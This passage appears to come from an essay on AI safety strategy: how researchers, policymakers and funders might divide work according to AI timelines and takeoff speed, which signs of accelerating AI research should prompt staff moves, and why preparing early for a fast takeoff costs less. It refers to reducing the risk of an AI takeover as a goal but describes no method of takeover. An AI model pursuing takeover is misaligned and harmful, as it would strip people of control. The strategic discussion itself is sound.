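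Forethought divides the work by what people can offer now. It finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field should concentrate on short timelines, while funders have more leverage if AI arrives later. Recruiting students and supporting candidates for junior political office also take years to have an effect. Forethought estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable on a medium timeline (its 2035 case) than on a short one (2027). Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the medium timeline would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points on the short one. These judgments are about timelines, but the same division of people applies to takeoff speed because Forethought expects an early takeoff to be fast.

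### Signs that people should move

The most direct sign of a fast takeoff would be AI greatly speeding up AI research. Frazier, citing OpenAI, writes that AI agents at the company do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labor. Adding the human's own day brings the total to 4.1 days. Taken literally, that exceeds the threefold gain in research productivity that ends the preparation phase of the Plan C roadmap.

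Yet Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. The companies measured different things, so both could be right. Agents may spend their extra days on less important tasks, or wait for chips to run experiments. If progress rose with the cube root of research labor, for example, 4.1 times as much labor would make progress only 1.6 times as fast. Researchers also concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops through which AI improvements lead to further improvements weren't yet self-sustaining.

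Together these readings suggest that a fast takeoff hadn't started by autumn 2026. They are much weaker evidence of how fast takeoff will be once it starts, because a feedback loop that isn't self-sustaining could soon become so.

Forecasts don't settle the matter either. Altman's and Amodei's dates for AGI are more than four years earlier than Metaculus's, and all of them predict when AGI will arrive, not how fast takeoff will be. Forethought's reasoning connects the two. AI will probably automate software research before chip design and chip production, and software can improve fastest. If better software alone doesn't set off an intelligence explosion in the next few years, a later one is more likely to depend on building factories. Each year without a sharp acceleration is therefore mild evidence for a slow takeoff.

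Organizations could agree now on which events would lead them to reassign staff. If a lab reported a twofold acceleration in two successive quarters, nonprofits could lend testers to the evaluators already inside it and start no new projects that need more than six months. If labs also began to withhold their best models from the public for a year or more, outsiders who depend on public models should try to become partial insiders or finish work they can hand over. If neither had happened by 2030, funders could put more into doctorates, new institutes and research that needs a decade.

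Preparing for a fast takeoff too early does less harm than preparing too late. An evaluator who spends 2027 getting to know a lab's systems can use that knowledge for years if takeoff is slow, but a student halfway through a doctorate can't graduate three years early when takeoff begins. People who can already fill the posts that depend on trust should therefore take those posts first, while students who can't yet fill them continue their training.
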